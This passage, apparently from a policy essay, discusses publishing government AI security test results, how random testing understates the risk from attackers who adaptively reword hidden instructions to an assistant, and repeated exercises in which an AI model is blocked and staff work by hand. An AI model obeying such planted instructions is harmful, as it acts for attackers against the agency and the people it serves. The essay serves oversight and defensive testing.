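Publishing a test report can help attackers. If a report named the benefits agency's unwatched database, they would know where to begin. But if agencies keep everything secret, Parliament, Congress and other agencies can't tell whether anyone has fixed the faults, or even whether there was a test.

Agencies can usually publish some test results and withhold the rest. Britain's audit office published the main findings for 58 systems without describing how to break into any of them. The benefits agency could publish the date of its exercise, the length of the disruption and the share of letters completed, and give the technical details only to its auditors. DOT&E published unclassified annual reports for decades, but all of them were gone from its website by 31 July 2026, according to Senator Warren's office. The letter's signatories said it was unclear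 what justified withholding them. There may be a good reason to withhold findings about a system that is still in use and still faulty, but it is harder to see one for withholding a report that was public for years.

Random testing can also understate the risk from attackers who adapt. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a hidden instruction to the assistant, and 20 of them work. A tester who tries 300 at random has a 55% chance of finding none, and would then report that the success rate is probably below 1%. That is correct, since the true rate is 0.2%, but an attacker can keep trying until one wording works and then use it every time. A test that finds no successful attacks is therefore better evidence if skilled testers had time to learn from their failures.

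Exercises that begin after the attacker has succeeded are less affected by improvements in attacking models. When the controllers block the model, it doesn't matter whether the imagined cause is an intruder, a bankrupt supplier or a president's order. Staff could have written the same number of letters by hand in July 2026 as in December, even though the best attacking models improved greatly in between. That number would change if caseworkers left or an intruder had also locked the case files. The agency could therefore repeat the withdrawal exercise once a year and after any large staff cut, with the files locked in some years, and repeat the attack tests whenever a much stronger model appears.
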